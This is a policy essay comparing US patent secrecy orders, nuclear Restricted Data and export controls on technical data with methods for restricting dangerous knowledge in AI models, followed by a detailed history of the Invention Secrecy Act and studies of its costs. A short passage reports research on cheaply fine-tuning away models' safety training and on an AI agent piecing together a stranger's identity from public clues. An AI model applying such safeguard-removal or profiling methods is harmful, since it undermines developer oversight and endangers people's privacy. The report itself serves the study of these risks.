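# Patent Secrecy Orders and Export Controls on Technical Data as Precedents for Restricting What AI Models Know

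## Ways of restricting technical knowledge, in law and in AI models

Most official secrecy in the United States concerns the government's own information. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), for example, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. For more than eighty years, though, the country has also restricted technical knowledge that private people developed themselves. It has used secrecy orders on patent applications, a special law for nuclear information, and export rules that cover designs and know-how as well as goods.

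Companies that build AI models have recently begun trying to restrict technical knowledge too. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a vast collection of text, some of which would help a person make a weapon. The developer may want a model that is good at biology except for the small part that could help someone do this. The older legal cases are useful here because in them, as with AI models, the knowledge was often already partly public when someone tried to restrict it.

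### Three legal regimes

The patent office can impose secrecy on an invention only after the inventor applies for a patent. If a defence agency or another authorised agency judges that publication would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order, which forbids disclosure of the invention and withholds the patent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page points out that an order can cover an invention that a private person made and owns without government support. The penalties in the U.S. Code's chapter *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* apply to anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention.

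Nuclear information can be classified without anyone filing an application. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, which follows the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, defines the category as all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the information from the category. Such information is called "born secret" because it is classified by subject alone, no matter who produced it. The nickname is slightly too strong for private work, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to decide in writing whether information generated outside a government contract counts.

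Export rules depend on where the knowledge goes, and they bind whoever sends it. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover "technical data", roughly the knowledge needed to make or operate a weapon. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "technology" for goods with both civil and military uses. The knowledge doesn't have to leave the country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* rule, an engineer in Ohio who releases controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the next office has made a "deemed export".

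These regimes overlap. The definition of *technical data* in the Code of Federal Regulations includes anything under an invention secrecy order, so arms-export rules also apply to a secret patent application. The regimes differ most in how they treat information that has become public. The export rules exclude most publicly available information, under the ITAR's exclusion for "public domain" information and the EAR's for "published" information. Under the nuclear rules, a leak of Restricted Data does not by itself end its classification, although officials will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is credible enough.

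### What a developer can do to a model

A model starts out as a long list of numbers that does nothing useful until training sets their values. A computer gives the model a passage of text, has it predict the next word or part of a word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. It repeats this over far more text than anyone could read. The finished numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. A fact that turns up in many documents is spread across a great many weights that also encode other facts, so there is no separate record of it to find and delete.

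Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training on examples picked for a purpose. Developers use it to make a model answer politely and refuse certain requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive them.

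How much this matters depends on who has the weights. A company can host a model, keeping the weights on its own computers and letting users send in questions over the internet, or it can release an open-weight model by posting the weights for anyone to download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed models by only several months.

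A developer can act at four points, and publishing the weights affects them very unequally.

| Point of action | What the developer does | What survives once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes chosen material before training (data filtering) | The gap in the model, until someone trains the material back in or supplies it with the question |
| Trained weights | Alters the model so that it no longer shows some knowledge (unlearning), or fine-tunes it to refuse | Whatever further fine-tuning fails to undo |
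| Answers | Monitors questions and replies, and blocks dangerous ones | Nothing, since users can run the model without the monitor |
| Access | Screens users, or gives some of them a weaker model | Nothing, since anyone can download the weights |

Tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to restore a removed capability, is relevant to the upper two rows. Refusals have done poorly on this measure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Filtering the training data is more resistant because the model has less dangerous knowledge to recover. However, O'Brien and Casper's team found that a model that had never learned the dangerous facts could still use them when they were supplied, for example, by a search tool.

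*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) disputes the focus on open weights. It argues that the weakness lies in fine-tuning itself, which many companies sell as a service on their hosted models. It describes an attack that compromised the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents. At that price, hosted models hardly seem safer, even though *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes such attacks as far cheaper on public weights. The two papers' figures come from different models and different attacks, however, so the comparison is unreliable. The better argument for treating open weights separately is that their release is permanent. A company that discovers abuse of its fine-tuning service can inspect the customers' examples, tighten the rules or shut the service down, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

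### Four steps from private to public

The law tends to sort information into secret and public, and a good deal of technical knowledge is neither. Semi-public knowledge is knowledge that some outsiders already hold, or whose parts are public but scattered. It occupies the middle two steps of a scale with four. Road distances make a harmless example:

1. *Held by one person.* A surveyor measures a track across private land, writes the length in her notebook and tells nobody.
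2. *Held by a few.* She gives the figure to the landowner and two colleagues, and a rival firm measures the same track for its own purposes.
3. *Public but scattered.* The distances between all the towns in a state appear on dozens of city and county maps. Anyone may consult them, but nobody has put them side by side.
4. *Gathered and posted online.* Somebody copies the distances into one table and puts it on a website.

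Knowledge moves up this scale easily but seldom moves back down. The rules for ordinary classification largely reflect this. Under the Obama administration's order, officials who want to reclassify information they have already declassified and released must show, among other things, that they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. That may be possible for three paper copies in an archive, but it is much less plausible for a web page that people have been copying for a week.

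A fact also does not have to pass through every step. The rival firm in the example measured the figure itself with a measuring wheel, without any leak, so an order silencing the surveyor would not have stopped the firm from getting it.

Information can be public while its accuracy remains uncertain. If five websites give five different lengths for the track, the person who knows which is right still has a secret. In the nuclear field, the Code of Federal Regulations forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on what they see in the open literature, on the ground that comment can do more damage than the original publication. So even at step four there may be something left to withhold, though less than the knowledge itself.

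### The compilation problem

Getting from the third step to the fourth takes only gathering, which raises the compilation problem. Facts that are harmless individually can be dangerous when somebody collects and orders them. In a much-quoted passage of *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a federal appeals court compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from "thousands of bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information". Executive Order 13526 accordingly allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that they do not reveal separately.

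*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on US secrecy practice and the source of the road-distance table, argues that classifying a compilation of open facts is usually a mistake. If every piece is open, an adversary can compile them too, so if the whole is dangerous, at least one piece should have been secret to begin with. The chapter also relays a puzzle: if the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the list of all 500 is secret, what is the status of a list of 23, or of 499? It does allow for compilers who add expert judgement. A clerk could produce the road-distance table, but a handbook of chemical data takes an expert who knows which published values to trust, and that judgement is new information that may deserve protection.

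The argument is convincing when applied to a foreign intelligence service, because it has plenty of clerks and some experts. It is weaker for a lone person with little training or time, for whom finding the pieces and telling the good ones from the bad may be most of the difficulty.

### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it is made, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts rarely allow one. The First Amendment Encyclopedia traces the doctrine to *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a state law that a judge had used to gag two journalists. In 1971 the Court ruled six to three that newspapers could go on printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. Publishers can still be prosecuted for what they print. Secrecy orders and export licences look much like prior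 restraints, so they face the same free-speech objection. The objection doesn't apply to a company that chooses to filter its own training data, because the First Amendment limits the government, but it could apply to a government order to filter.

### Does a model change the answer?

Any restriction can be judged at each step of the scale by what it still achieves and the burden it imposes. The effects at the two ends seem fairly clear in advance. An order that reaches the only person who knows something can keep it secret until somebody else has the same idea, but it burdens that person. An order restricting a table that is already on the web does little except burden the people who obey it. Most of the disagreement is about the cases in between, where AI models are also most likely to matter.

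One reason is that a model can gather the facts itself. The privacy paper *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as web search, might identify a stranger. The stranger posts a conference's acceptance email with the name masked and calls it a "first paper". Another post mentions good food near campus and shows the city. The conference's public list supplies paper titles, universities and author order. No single clue identifies the person, but together they narrow the search a great deal. Here step three becomes very like step four, except that only one user sees the result and there is no posted document to find or take down. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a reply to a single user is not publication, so an answer assembled from public facts might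 still fall outside the exclusions for public information.

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between repeating dangerous facts that are already online and deriving new ones, which future models may do. A model that could do this expert work would produce knowledge that no person had held before, and filtering out the known facts might not prevent it.

All this suggests that models make restriction harder, but hosted models could also provide a point of control that patent and export law never had for scattered knowledge. When knowledge is spread across many libraries and websites, there is no one in particular to restrain. If people come to rely on a few hosted models to find and assemble it, the companies that run those models can refuse requests, keep records or turn customers away. How useful this control is depends on how many users would download an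 open-weight model instead, and on what that model's developer had left out of it.

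## Secrecy orders on private patent applications

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make and sell an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor must describe it fully enough for a skilled person in the field to build it, and the patent office publishes the description. This is a good exchange for most inventions, but if the invention is a weapon or something that defeats one, publication would give foreign armies instructions for building it.

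During both world wars, Congress let officials withhold patents until the fighting ended. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended the practice into peacetime. One reason for the timing, according to Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), was that the United States was about to sign its peace treaty with Japan, which would have ended the wartime orders and released the patents they covered. The Act now forms sections 181 to 188 of the patent title of the U.S. Code.

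### From application to order

Every patent application goes through a security screen, whoever files it. The best recent figures come from a lawsuit over whether patent examiners may bargain through a union. The union, which wanted the security work to look minor, told the court that 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners do the screening and spend little more than two minutes on each application, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The government wanted the work to look important. Bloomberg Government's *Two More Unions to Push District Court to Block Trump CBA Order* (2025) reports that a patent office executive declared that screeners flag nearly 20% of applications for a further look. Both accounts could easily be right, because an examiner can notice in two minutes that an application concerns radar, for example, but would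 need longer to judge whether the radar is dangerous.

The screeners compare applications with the Patent Security Category Review List, the current edition of which is classified. The Federation of American Scientists obtained the 1971 edition through a freedom-of-information request. Nestor highlights its entries for chemical warfare agents, solar photovoltaic generators, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare, along with a catch-all for weapons systems whose components produce "a unique result". The 2009 edition has the same broad headings, but the government blacked out nearly everything beneath them, so an inventor can learn that "Vehicles" are sensitive but not which ones. Britain released a similar list in 2008 with few deletions, which makes Nestor doubt that the American deletions were necessary.

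When an application matches the list, the patent office lets the defence agencies inspect it. If the government has a property interest in the invention, for example because it paid for the research, the Act requires an agency to believe only that publication "might" harm national security. For a purely private invention, the agency must conclude that publication "would" do so. This stricter test gives private inventors more protection in principle, but the agency applies it alone and holds no hearing. If the agency finds that the test is met, the Commissioner for Patents must issue the order.

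### Three kinds of order

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) distinguishes three types of secrecy order in *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026), its justification for the paperwork it asks of applicants. A Type 1 order works much like an export rule. It is meant to prevent unlawful exports while allowing the widest possible use of the technical data. Under this mildest kind of order, the owner may still disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The owner may also file for a patent in certain friendly countries.

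Type 2 orders apply to applications that contain classified technical data, and the holder must treat them like any other classified document. Type 3 is the general order, used for cases that fit neither Type 1 nor Type 2 and for requests from agencies outside the Defense Department. It can amount to a complete ban on disclosure for a holder who lacks the permits and cleared facilities that a defence contractor would already have.

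The term "secret patent" covers a good deal of information that isn't secret in the ordinary sense. An American engineer may be able to discuss an invention under a Type 1 secrecy order with an American customer, but not with a foreign colleague, even one in the next office.

### What the applicant may and may not do

A secrecy order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it annually for as long as it considers this necessary. The one-year limit had little practical effect until 1979 because orders in force during a declared national emergency last until six months after the emergency ends, and the one President Truman declared in 1950 had continued for nearly three decades. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) found that agencies have since renewed most existing orders year after year.

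The patent office continues to examine an application while a secrecy order is in force. If it finds the invention patentable, it stops there and withholds the patent. If the examiner issues a final rejection, the applicant must appeal to keep the application alive, but the office normally won't hear the appeal until the agency that requested the order drops it. An inventor can therefore spend years paying a lawyer to pursue a patent that the office can't grant while the order lasts.

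Sections 184 and 185 stop inventors from avoiding the screen by filing in another country first. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to file for a patent abroad until six months after filing at home, and anyone who files abroad without one can lose the right to an American patent. Applying to the USPTO counts as asking for the licence. This part of the Act affects far more people than secrecy orders do. Each year, the USPTO expects more than 7,000 petitions for faster licences, 144 from people who filed abroad by mistake and want a licence after the fact, and 26 in total from people under secrecy orders.

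Deliberate disclosure carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, under the provision reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Penalty*. Under Section 182, the patent office may also treat the invention as abandoned from the day of the violation, in which case the inventor loses both the patent and any claim for compensation. For a company with a valuable invention, this loss is probably a greater threat than the criminal penalties.

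### How many orders there are

The federal fiscal year ends on September 30. The table combines the yearly counts that the Federation of American Scientists obtained from the patent office with two later accounts for 2025. A "John Doe" order applies to a private inventor whose work had no government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2013).

| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New | Rescinded | "John Doe" orders |
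|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The 2025 row relies on less official sources than the others. The total and the 18 John Doe orders come from *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026). The new and rescinded orders come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web page evidently updated after its stated date. Its figures are credible because they account exactly for the change from the official 2024 total to Hansen's 2025 total.

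The union's figure of about 50 orders a year was too low for 2024 and 2025. Lone inventors did not account for the jump to 356 in 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, the Navy requested 168 of those orders and the Air Force 113, and none was a John Doe order, the kind imposed on private inventors. Over the five years to 2024, private inventors received 76 of 674 new orders, or about one in nine. Slightly more than half of all the new orders were Type 1, which covers export-controlled technical data.

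A private inventor is very unlikely to receive a secrecy order, and Hansen has never encountered one in more than 25 years of practice. But once imposed, orders are rarely lifted. In those same five years, agencies released 81 inventions while holding about 6,000, a rate of less than 0.3% a year. Some of the inventions still held presumably matter to national security, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them do, because most military electronics go out of date quickly, though nobody outside the government can check.

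### Two cipher inventors in 1978

In the spring of 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, obtained secrecy orders on two civilian inventions for private communication. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on a device for enciphering data. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, had worked with three partners to design the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler that would have let ordinary people protect their telephone calls from eavesdroppers.

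Both men disclosed that they had received secrecy orders. Davida's university protested publicly, and his order was lifted within a couple of months. Nicolai and his partners went to the press, and the NSA relented later the same year. No court ruled on either order, so neither set a precedent for what the agency may restrict.

The publicity was clearly part of the reason, and another part was most likely that the orders could achieve so little. Academics were already publishing new ciphers in open journals, and in 1977 the government had issued a complete cipher of its own, the Data Encryption Standard, for public use. Silencing Davida would have kept one design off the market without restricting the rest of the field.

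Davida, a professor, came under the Act only because he applied for a patent, which has no bearing on how useful his cipher would have been to a foreign government. The NSA's director almost conceded this in 1979. If "the individual" had chosen to publish in academic journals, he said in a remark that Nestor quotes, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". Davida could have sent the same design to a journal, and the NSA would have had no power under the Act to stop him.

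### Damnjanovic and the price of a secret invention

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple, resisted for much longer. They had devised a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid from the back of the plane. The government put their work under secrecy in 2009 and eventually imposed two orders. According to their lawyer, FBI agents came to their home to warn them not to talk about it.

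After about five years of appeals within the government, the couple sued the Air Force and the Defense Department in May 2014, claiming rights to free speech and to compensation for property. A judge dismissed part of the case in September 2015. The government had lifted the orders before any trial, and it settled on December 1, 2015 for a lump sum of $63,000, according to court papers listed by the Federation of American Scientists. The couple therefore received roughly $10,000 between them for each year since the first order, before legal fees. Even this was a rare success, because most private inventors who seek compensation get nothing.

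Section 183 gives inventors two ways to seek compensation. An inventor can apply to the agency that requested the order as soon as the patent office finds the invention otherwise patentable. If they can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to three-quarters of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. Or the inventor can wait until the agency lifts the order and the patent issues, then sue directly in the Court of Federal Claims. Either way, the inventor has to prove the damage.

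In an ordinary patent case, the owner of a patented bicycle lock who sues a company for copying it can show how many locks the copier sold, how far her own sales fell, and what other manufacturers paid her for a licence. This evidence exists only because people knew about the lock. An inventor whose secrecy order came before the first sale has no sales to compare, no licence fees and no copier. She may not even be able to show the device to an investor who could testify that he would have backed it. A court can't assume the invention would have succeeded either, because plenty of patented products fail. Hansen likewise argues that compensation can't be speculative, and that an invention that hasn't reached the market offers little beyond speculation.

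The courts have removed some of the obstacles to compensation. Otto Halpern, a physicist with a method for evading radar, sued in the 1950s while his invention was still secret. The government argued that he had to wait until it lifted the order, which would have let it postpone his claim indefinitely by renewing the order. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1958 and held that a judge could try such a case behind closed doors. But inventors still lack a sales record to help prove their damages. James Constant, a Californian whose radar tracking system was under an order from 1969 to 1971, lost his claim for damages in 1982. A House committee had concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

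A rival selling the same invention in another country would be the best evidence of what the secret invention is worth, and also the best evidence that the secrecy order is pointless.

### When the invention is already public

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an applicant can petition the government to rescind a secrecy order because the information is already public. The petition must state the facts that make the order "ineffectual or futile", in the words of the regulation, which BlueIron, a patent firm, summarises. If the applicant relies on earlier publications or patents, the petition must identify them completely and should include copies.

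Publication does not end the order automatically. The patent office forwards the petition to the defence agency that asked for secrecy, and that agency decides whether secrecy has become futile. An applicant who loses can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce but, as Hansen notes, cannot simply ask a court to lift the order. Nestor thinks the appeal has little chance when the applicant may not know why the agency objected. USPTO expects only about five rescission petitions a year, although more than 6,500 orders are in effect. The number may be low partly because defence contractors hold many of the inventions and have little reason to quarrel with their main customer.

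Secrecy orders make some allowance for what people already know. A typical order covers the invention's subject matter, "including unpublished details", and forbids the applicant to tell anyone who was not aware of it before the order's date. The applicant may still discuss it with colleagues who already knew. The mention of unpublished details matters more. If a magazine article about a missile decoy revealed the principle but left out the right mixture of chemicals, the agency could reasonably say that the part worth protecting was still private.

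An applicant who petitions to lift the order by showing that the invention is already public also risks losing the patent. A new combination of old parts can be patentable, so if the petition shows only that the parts were public, the agency can reply that the combination was not. If the petition shows that somebody else had published the whole combination before the filing date, it has probably defeated the patent application along with the order. The applicant would also lose compensation, which depends on the invention being patentable. A publication that appeared after filing is safer evidence because it shows that secrecy has failed without showing that the invention was old.

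A second inventor who reaches the same idea independently can publish her own work without breaking the order, because the criminal penalty applies only to people who know of it. If she or any other independent inventor applies for an American patent, the screeners may catch that application too, and the agency can request another order.

Secrecy orders mostly can't reach foreign inventors. The Federation of American Scientists lists secrecy agreements with fifteen countries, from Italy in 1952 to South Korea in 1991, as well as several within NATO. Under such an agreement, an ally can keep an American invention secret and the United States can do the same for the ally's, as it did with nine orders of foreign origin in 2024. An inventor in a country without an agreement can publish freely and can patent the same idea in markets where an American under a secrecy order may not file. The American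 keeps her earlier filing date in the United States, but by the time the agency lifts the order, she may have lost the chance to patent her invention elsewhere.

Inventors can also publish their own inventions before applying for a patent. American law gives them twelve months after disclosure to apply. Nestor argues that a reform in force since 2013 made this gap in the Act larger. The reform widened the grace period for disclosures abroad and lets an early disclosure protect the inventor against rivals who later publish the same idea, so inventors now have a reason to publish before filing. She admits that most well-advised inventors won't, because many other countries give little or no grace period and an early disclosure would forfeit their foreign patents. This seems right, and it means the Act is less effective with amateurs who rush to publish than with careful companies that plan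 to patent abroad.

Nestor still offers one defence of catching the invention at filing. She suggests that a dangerous device posted online is less threatening than the same device with a patent, because the patent makes it look legitimate and its owner will probably market it. That may be true for a physical product, but it is much less convincing for a cipher or a chemical process, because a reader can use the description without buying anything, and a description posted online works just as well as one in a patent.

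### Economic security and free speech

In April 2012 the patent office asked the public whether the government should also hold back patent applications whose publication would harm the nation's economic security. The concern was that foreign competitors could start copying an invention as soon as the office published the application, which it normally does eighteen months after filing and often before granting a patent. But a secrecy order would be an odd remedy, because it would also keep the invention from American manufacturers and investors and stop the inventor from seeking patents in the countries where copying was likely. An economic security standard would have no clear limit either, since almost every valuable patent affects the economy. The government did not adopt the proposal, and the Act still requires harm to national security for a secrecy order.

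The boundary between national security and economic interest is not very firm. Robertson (2025), in *US patent head defends examiner 'national security' designation*, reports that in the union lawsuit the acting commissioner for patents justified calling examiners' work "national security" by citing patents' contribution to the economy. That argument concerned labour law and did not impose secrecy on anyone, but an official who reads "national security" so broadly in one statute might be tempted to do the same in another.

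The government's case for the existing system is stronger. A patent specification is unusually useful to an adversary because the law requires it to be usable as instructions. Military inventions come out of peacetime research, so an Act that applied only in wartime would take effect too late. In 2025, the White House defended the patent office's security role by citing the office's duty to prevent disclosures that could harm national security (Government Executive, 2025). Supporters can also argue that applying for a patent is voluntary, and that an inventor who asks the government for a monopoly must let it review the invention first.

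That argument is fair, but the order restricts more than the patent. An inventor who withdraws the application still can't disclose the invention, even though the information never belonged to the government. Nestor compares this with the Pentagon Papers, which the government wrote and classified. She asks how officials can block disclosure of one private application among half a million if they couldn't stop publication of the Papers. She thinks a particular inventor could have a good case against a particular order, but she doesn't conclude that the whole Act is unconstitutional, because some inventions probably are dangerous enough to justify a prior restraint.

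Such an inventor would have trouble getting a court to rule. In 2013 the Federation of American Scientists could find no court case challenging a John Doe order on free-speech grounds. The Damnjanovics raised a free-speech challenge in 2014, and the government lifted their orders and settled. Once an order is lifted, the government can argue that a judge has nothing left to stop. Nestor therefore proposes that inventors keep the right to bring the free-speech claim after an order is lifted, so that an agency could no longer avoid a ruling by lifting only the order being challenged.

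## The wartime patent secrecy programme, 1940 to 1945

It is hard to study an invention that is still secret, so most arguments about secrecy orders rest on a few cases like Davida's cipher. The Second World War left a much better record. Between July 1940 and the summer of 1945, the patent office placed more than 11,000 applications under secrecy, about one in 25 of those filed. When the war ended, it released nearly all those still secret on a single day. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Gross (2022) used the agencies' files to measure what harm this secrecy did and whether it worked.

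### How the programme ran

Congress first authorised secrecy orders in October 1917, but officials made little systematic use of them before the First World War ended. Congress revived the law on July 1, 1940, soon after the fall of France and more than a year before the United States entered the war. At first, an inventor who disobeyed an order risked losing only the patent. In August 1941 Congress added prison and a fine as penalties, and barred Americans from filing for patents abroad without permission.

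Examiners sent any application that seemed to concern national defence to a new office, where staff from four wartime agencies reviewed it. A reviewer at the War Production Board said he asked whether the invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the application could help the enemy. One agency's recommendation was enough for a secrecy order. The agencies could lift an order if the enemy turned out to have comparable technology already, but lifting any order required all four to agree and took two to six months, so they seldom did it before 1945.

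Inventors had no right of appeal, but they could offer a secret invention to the government. The patent office treated applications as private property, so without such an offer a useful weapon could have gone unused for the whole war. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), an earlier version of the study, gives year-by-year army figures showing that owners had offered nearly half of the secret inventions by March 1945.

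The orders fell heavily on a few fields. Among applications that later became patents, they covered 71% of those in cryptography in the peak year, 62% in synthetic resins and rubber, and 61% in radar.

On August 30, 1945, the new Commissioner of Patents, Casper Ooms, met the agencies and issued a General Rescinding Order. It cancelled all outstanding secrecy orders effective November 30, except those on applications the agencies asked him to exempt. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions. Gross excludes the atomic bomb project's patents from his analysis. Officials at the August meeting also discussed keeping the system in peacetime. Some worried that it would lead inventors to conceal their work, and that civilians would no longer find the faults in equipment such as radar before the military needed it.

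### Why the mass release is useful

Officials deliberately chose the important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading. When checking whether an invention is new, a patent examiner lists earlier patents that resemble it. Economists count these citations as a rough measure of how much later work an invention led to. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year, which on its own would suggest that secrecy makes inventions more influential.

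The mass release allows a fairer comparison because most orders ended together, so the length of an invention's secrecy depended largely on when the inventor filed. Secrecy added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent on applications from 1940, 1.3 years on those from 1942, and no measurable delay on those from 1945. If secrecy does harm, secret patents from 1940 should compare worse with ordinary patents from the same year than those from 1945 do. Economists call this a natural experiment because events outside the researcher's control determined how long each invention stayed secret.

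The comparison fails if officials became more selective as the war went on, because the later secret inventions would then have been better than the earlier ones. Gross found no sign of this. The share of reviewed applications that officials made secret rose from around 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945. If the rise means they were lowering their standard, his method would understate the harm.

He identified 8,475 of the secret applications, about three-quarters of the total, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. He compared them with 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy and decided not to restrict. This was an unusually good comparison group because these inventions were also close to military work. If something about sensitive fields in general had caused the later differences, they should have shown the same pattern.

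### What secrecy cost inventors

To measure the effect on firms, Gross studied those that had patented in a field before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order in it. He calculated the share of each firm's wartime applications in the field that became secret, then checked whether the firm patented there again after the war. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the probability of patenting again for a firm with all of its applications under secrecy, compared with a firm that had almost none.

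| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without a wartime research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| With a wartime research contract | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Fewer than 20 pre-war patents | −67 | −65 | −40 |

These large effects describe an extreme case. By the same estimate, a firm with a quarter of its applications under secrecy would be about seven percentage points less likely to return to the field in the late 1940s. A separate test suggests that the firms with the highest shares of secret applications account for most of the effect.

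Patent records can't show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped patenting. A firm that had lost several years to a secrecy order might reasonably keep its next invention to itself. Gross thinks the firms cut back or redirected their research, because small firms changed most, even though large firms can switch to trade secrets more easily. His inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Either response is a problem for a government that relies on patent applications to find sensitive inventions, because it won't learn of inventions that firms don't try to patent.

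Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross took 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war and looked for them in the catalogues of Du Pont, the country's largest chemical manufacturer. Of the 45 terms from secret patents, none appeared in the 1944 catalogue and one appeared in the 1946 catalogue. If they had appeared at the same rate as the other new terms, there would have been four or five in each. By 1955 the difference had almost disappeared. The sample is small and covers only one company, and a missing product may have had a substitute under another name.

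The evidence on later inventors is more mixed. Across all patents, Gross found no effect of longer secrecy on whether a patent was ever cited. But among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited than those from 1940, after he allowed for differences between years and fields. Since 86% of these firms' patents were cited at least once, this is a relative increase of about 15%. Patents that officials reviewed but left open showed no such pattern.

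There is a good explanation for why this effect appears only in a subgroup, though such effects deserve some suspicion. Government contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with suppliers, and some industries apparently did not take the orders literally. Gross found in the minutes of the August 1945 meeting that an official responsible for petroleum said "secrecy orders strictly interpreted would have hampered" the industry. Firms outside these groups faced the full restriction.

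Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and the gap later closes. Inventors seem to have lost a few years of follow-up work, but they did not permanently forget the ideas.

### Did the secrets stay out of view?

Gross tested this by tracking 1,143 word stems that first appeared in a patent title between 1940 and 1945, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He counted their use each year from 1935 to 1955 in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, writers used the words from secret patents no more than the other new words. Use of the words from secret patents jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for the next ten years. In the scanned books, there was no such jump for words from patents that officials had reviewed but left open. Gross concludes that the policy was relatively effective.

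The jump is good evidence that something kept these subjects out of print during the war, but it may not have been the patent orders. The military was also classifying its own research, and much of that secrecy ended in 1945 too. Gross acknowledges these other measures, but his method can't separate their effects from those of the patent orders. Public interest also changed. In his summary for general readers, Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples of words from secret patents, but after Hiroshima people would have written far more about fission whatever the patent office did.

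Two of these three words were already public. Alexander Fleming published the name penicillin in 1929, and physicists were using "fission" in print in 1939. A word can therefore be new to patent titles even when specialists already know the idea and only the details of a particular process are still private. Counting words shows how much people wrote about a subject, but not whether they knew those details.

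The evidence from Google's book collection also cannot show what the enemy knew, which the programme was meant to limit. Germany built its own radar without reading American patent applications. An American invention could be missing from every book in the collection while a German laboratory was working on the same thing.

### Secrecy orders from 1982 to 2000

Examiners' citations appear on American patents only from February 1947, so Gross could not track later invention while the wartime orders were in force. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, did this for patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders had since been lifted.

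Nobody can cite a secret patent, so the researchers studied the published patents that the secret invention built on. Suppose two antenna patents from 1980 have each received two citations by 1988. That year, one inventor improves the first antenna and receives a secrecy order, while another improves the second and gets an ordinary patent. The researchers would then count each 1980 patent's new citations. If the two patents were equally promising until 1988, fewer new citations for the first would suggest that keeping its improvement secret held other inventors back.

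They matched the older patents by field, filing year, whether the owner was American, and number of citations up to the date of the order. For secrecy orders that lasted more than three years, this left 505 older patents on the secret side and 1,244 on the open side. Those on the secret side received about 41% fewer citations than average while the order was in force. Five years after the secret patent's eventual publication, the cumulative shortfall was 45%. A statistical model better suited to counts gives 29% and 33%, so the exact size is uncertain. When they counted patents with similar text instead of citations, they again found a shortfall. Orders of less than a year had no measurable effect, as expected, because patents then stayed unpublished for about that long anyway.

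One objection is that the follow-up inventions existed but were themselves secret. The study can't rule this out completely, but it found a decline even in fields where none of the patents in its data had received a secrecy order, and among companies that did no research for the Defense Department. Much of the decline was therefore probably real.

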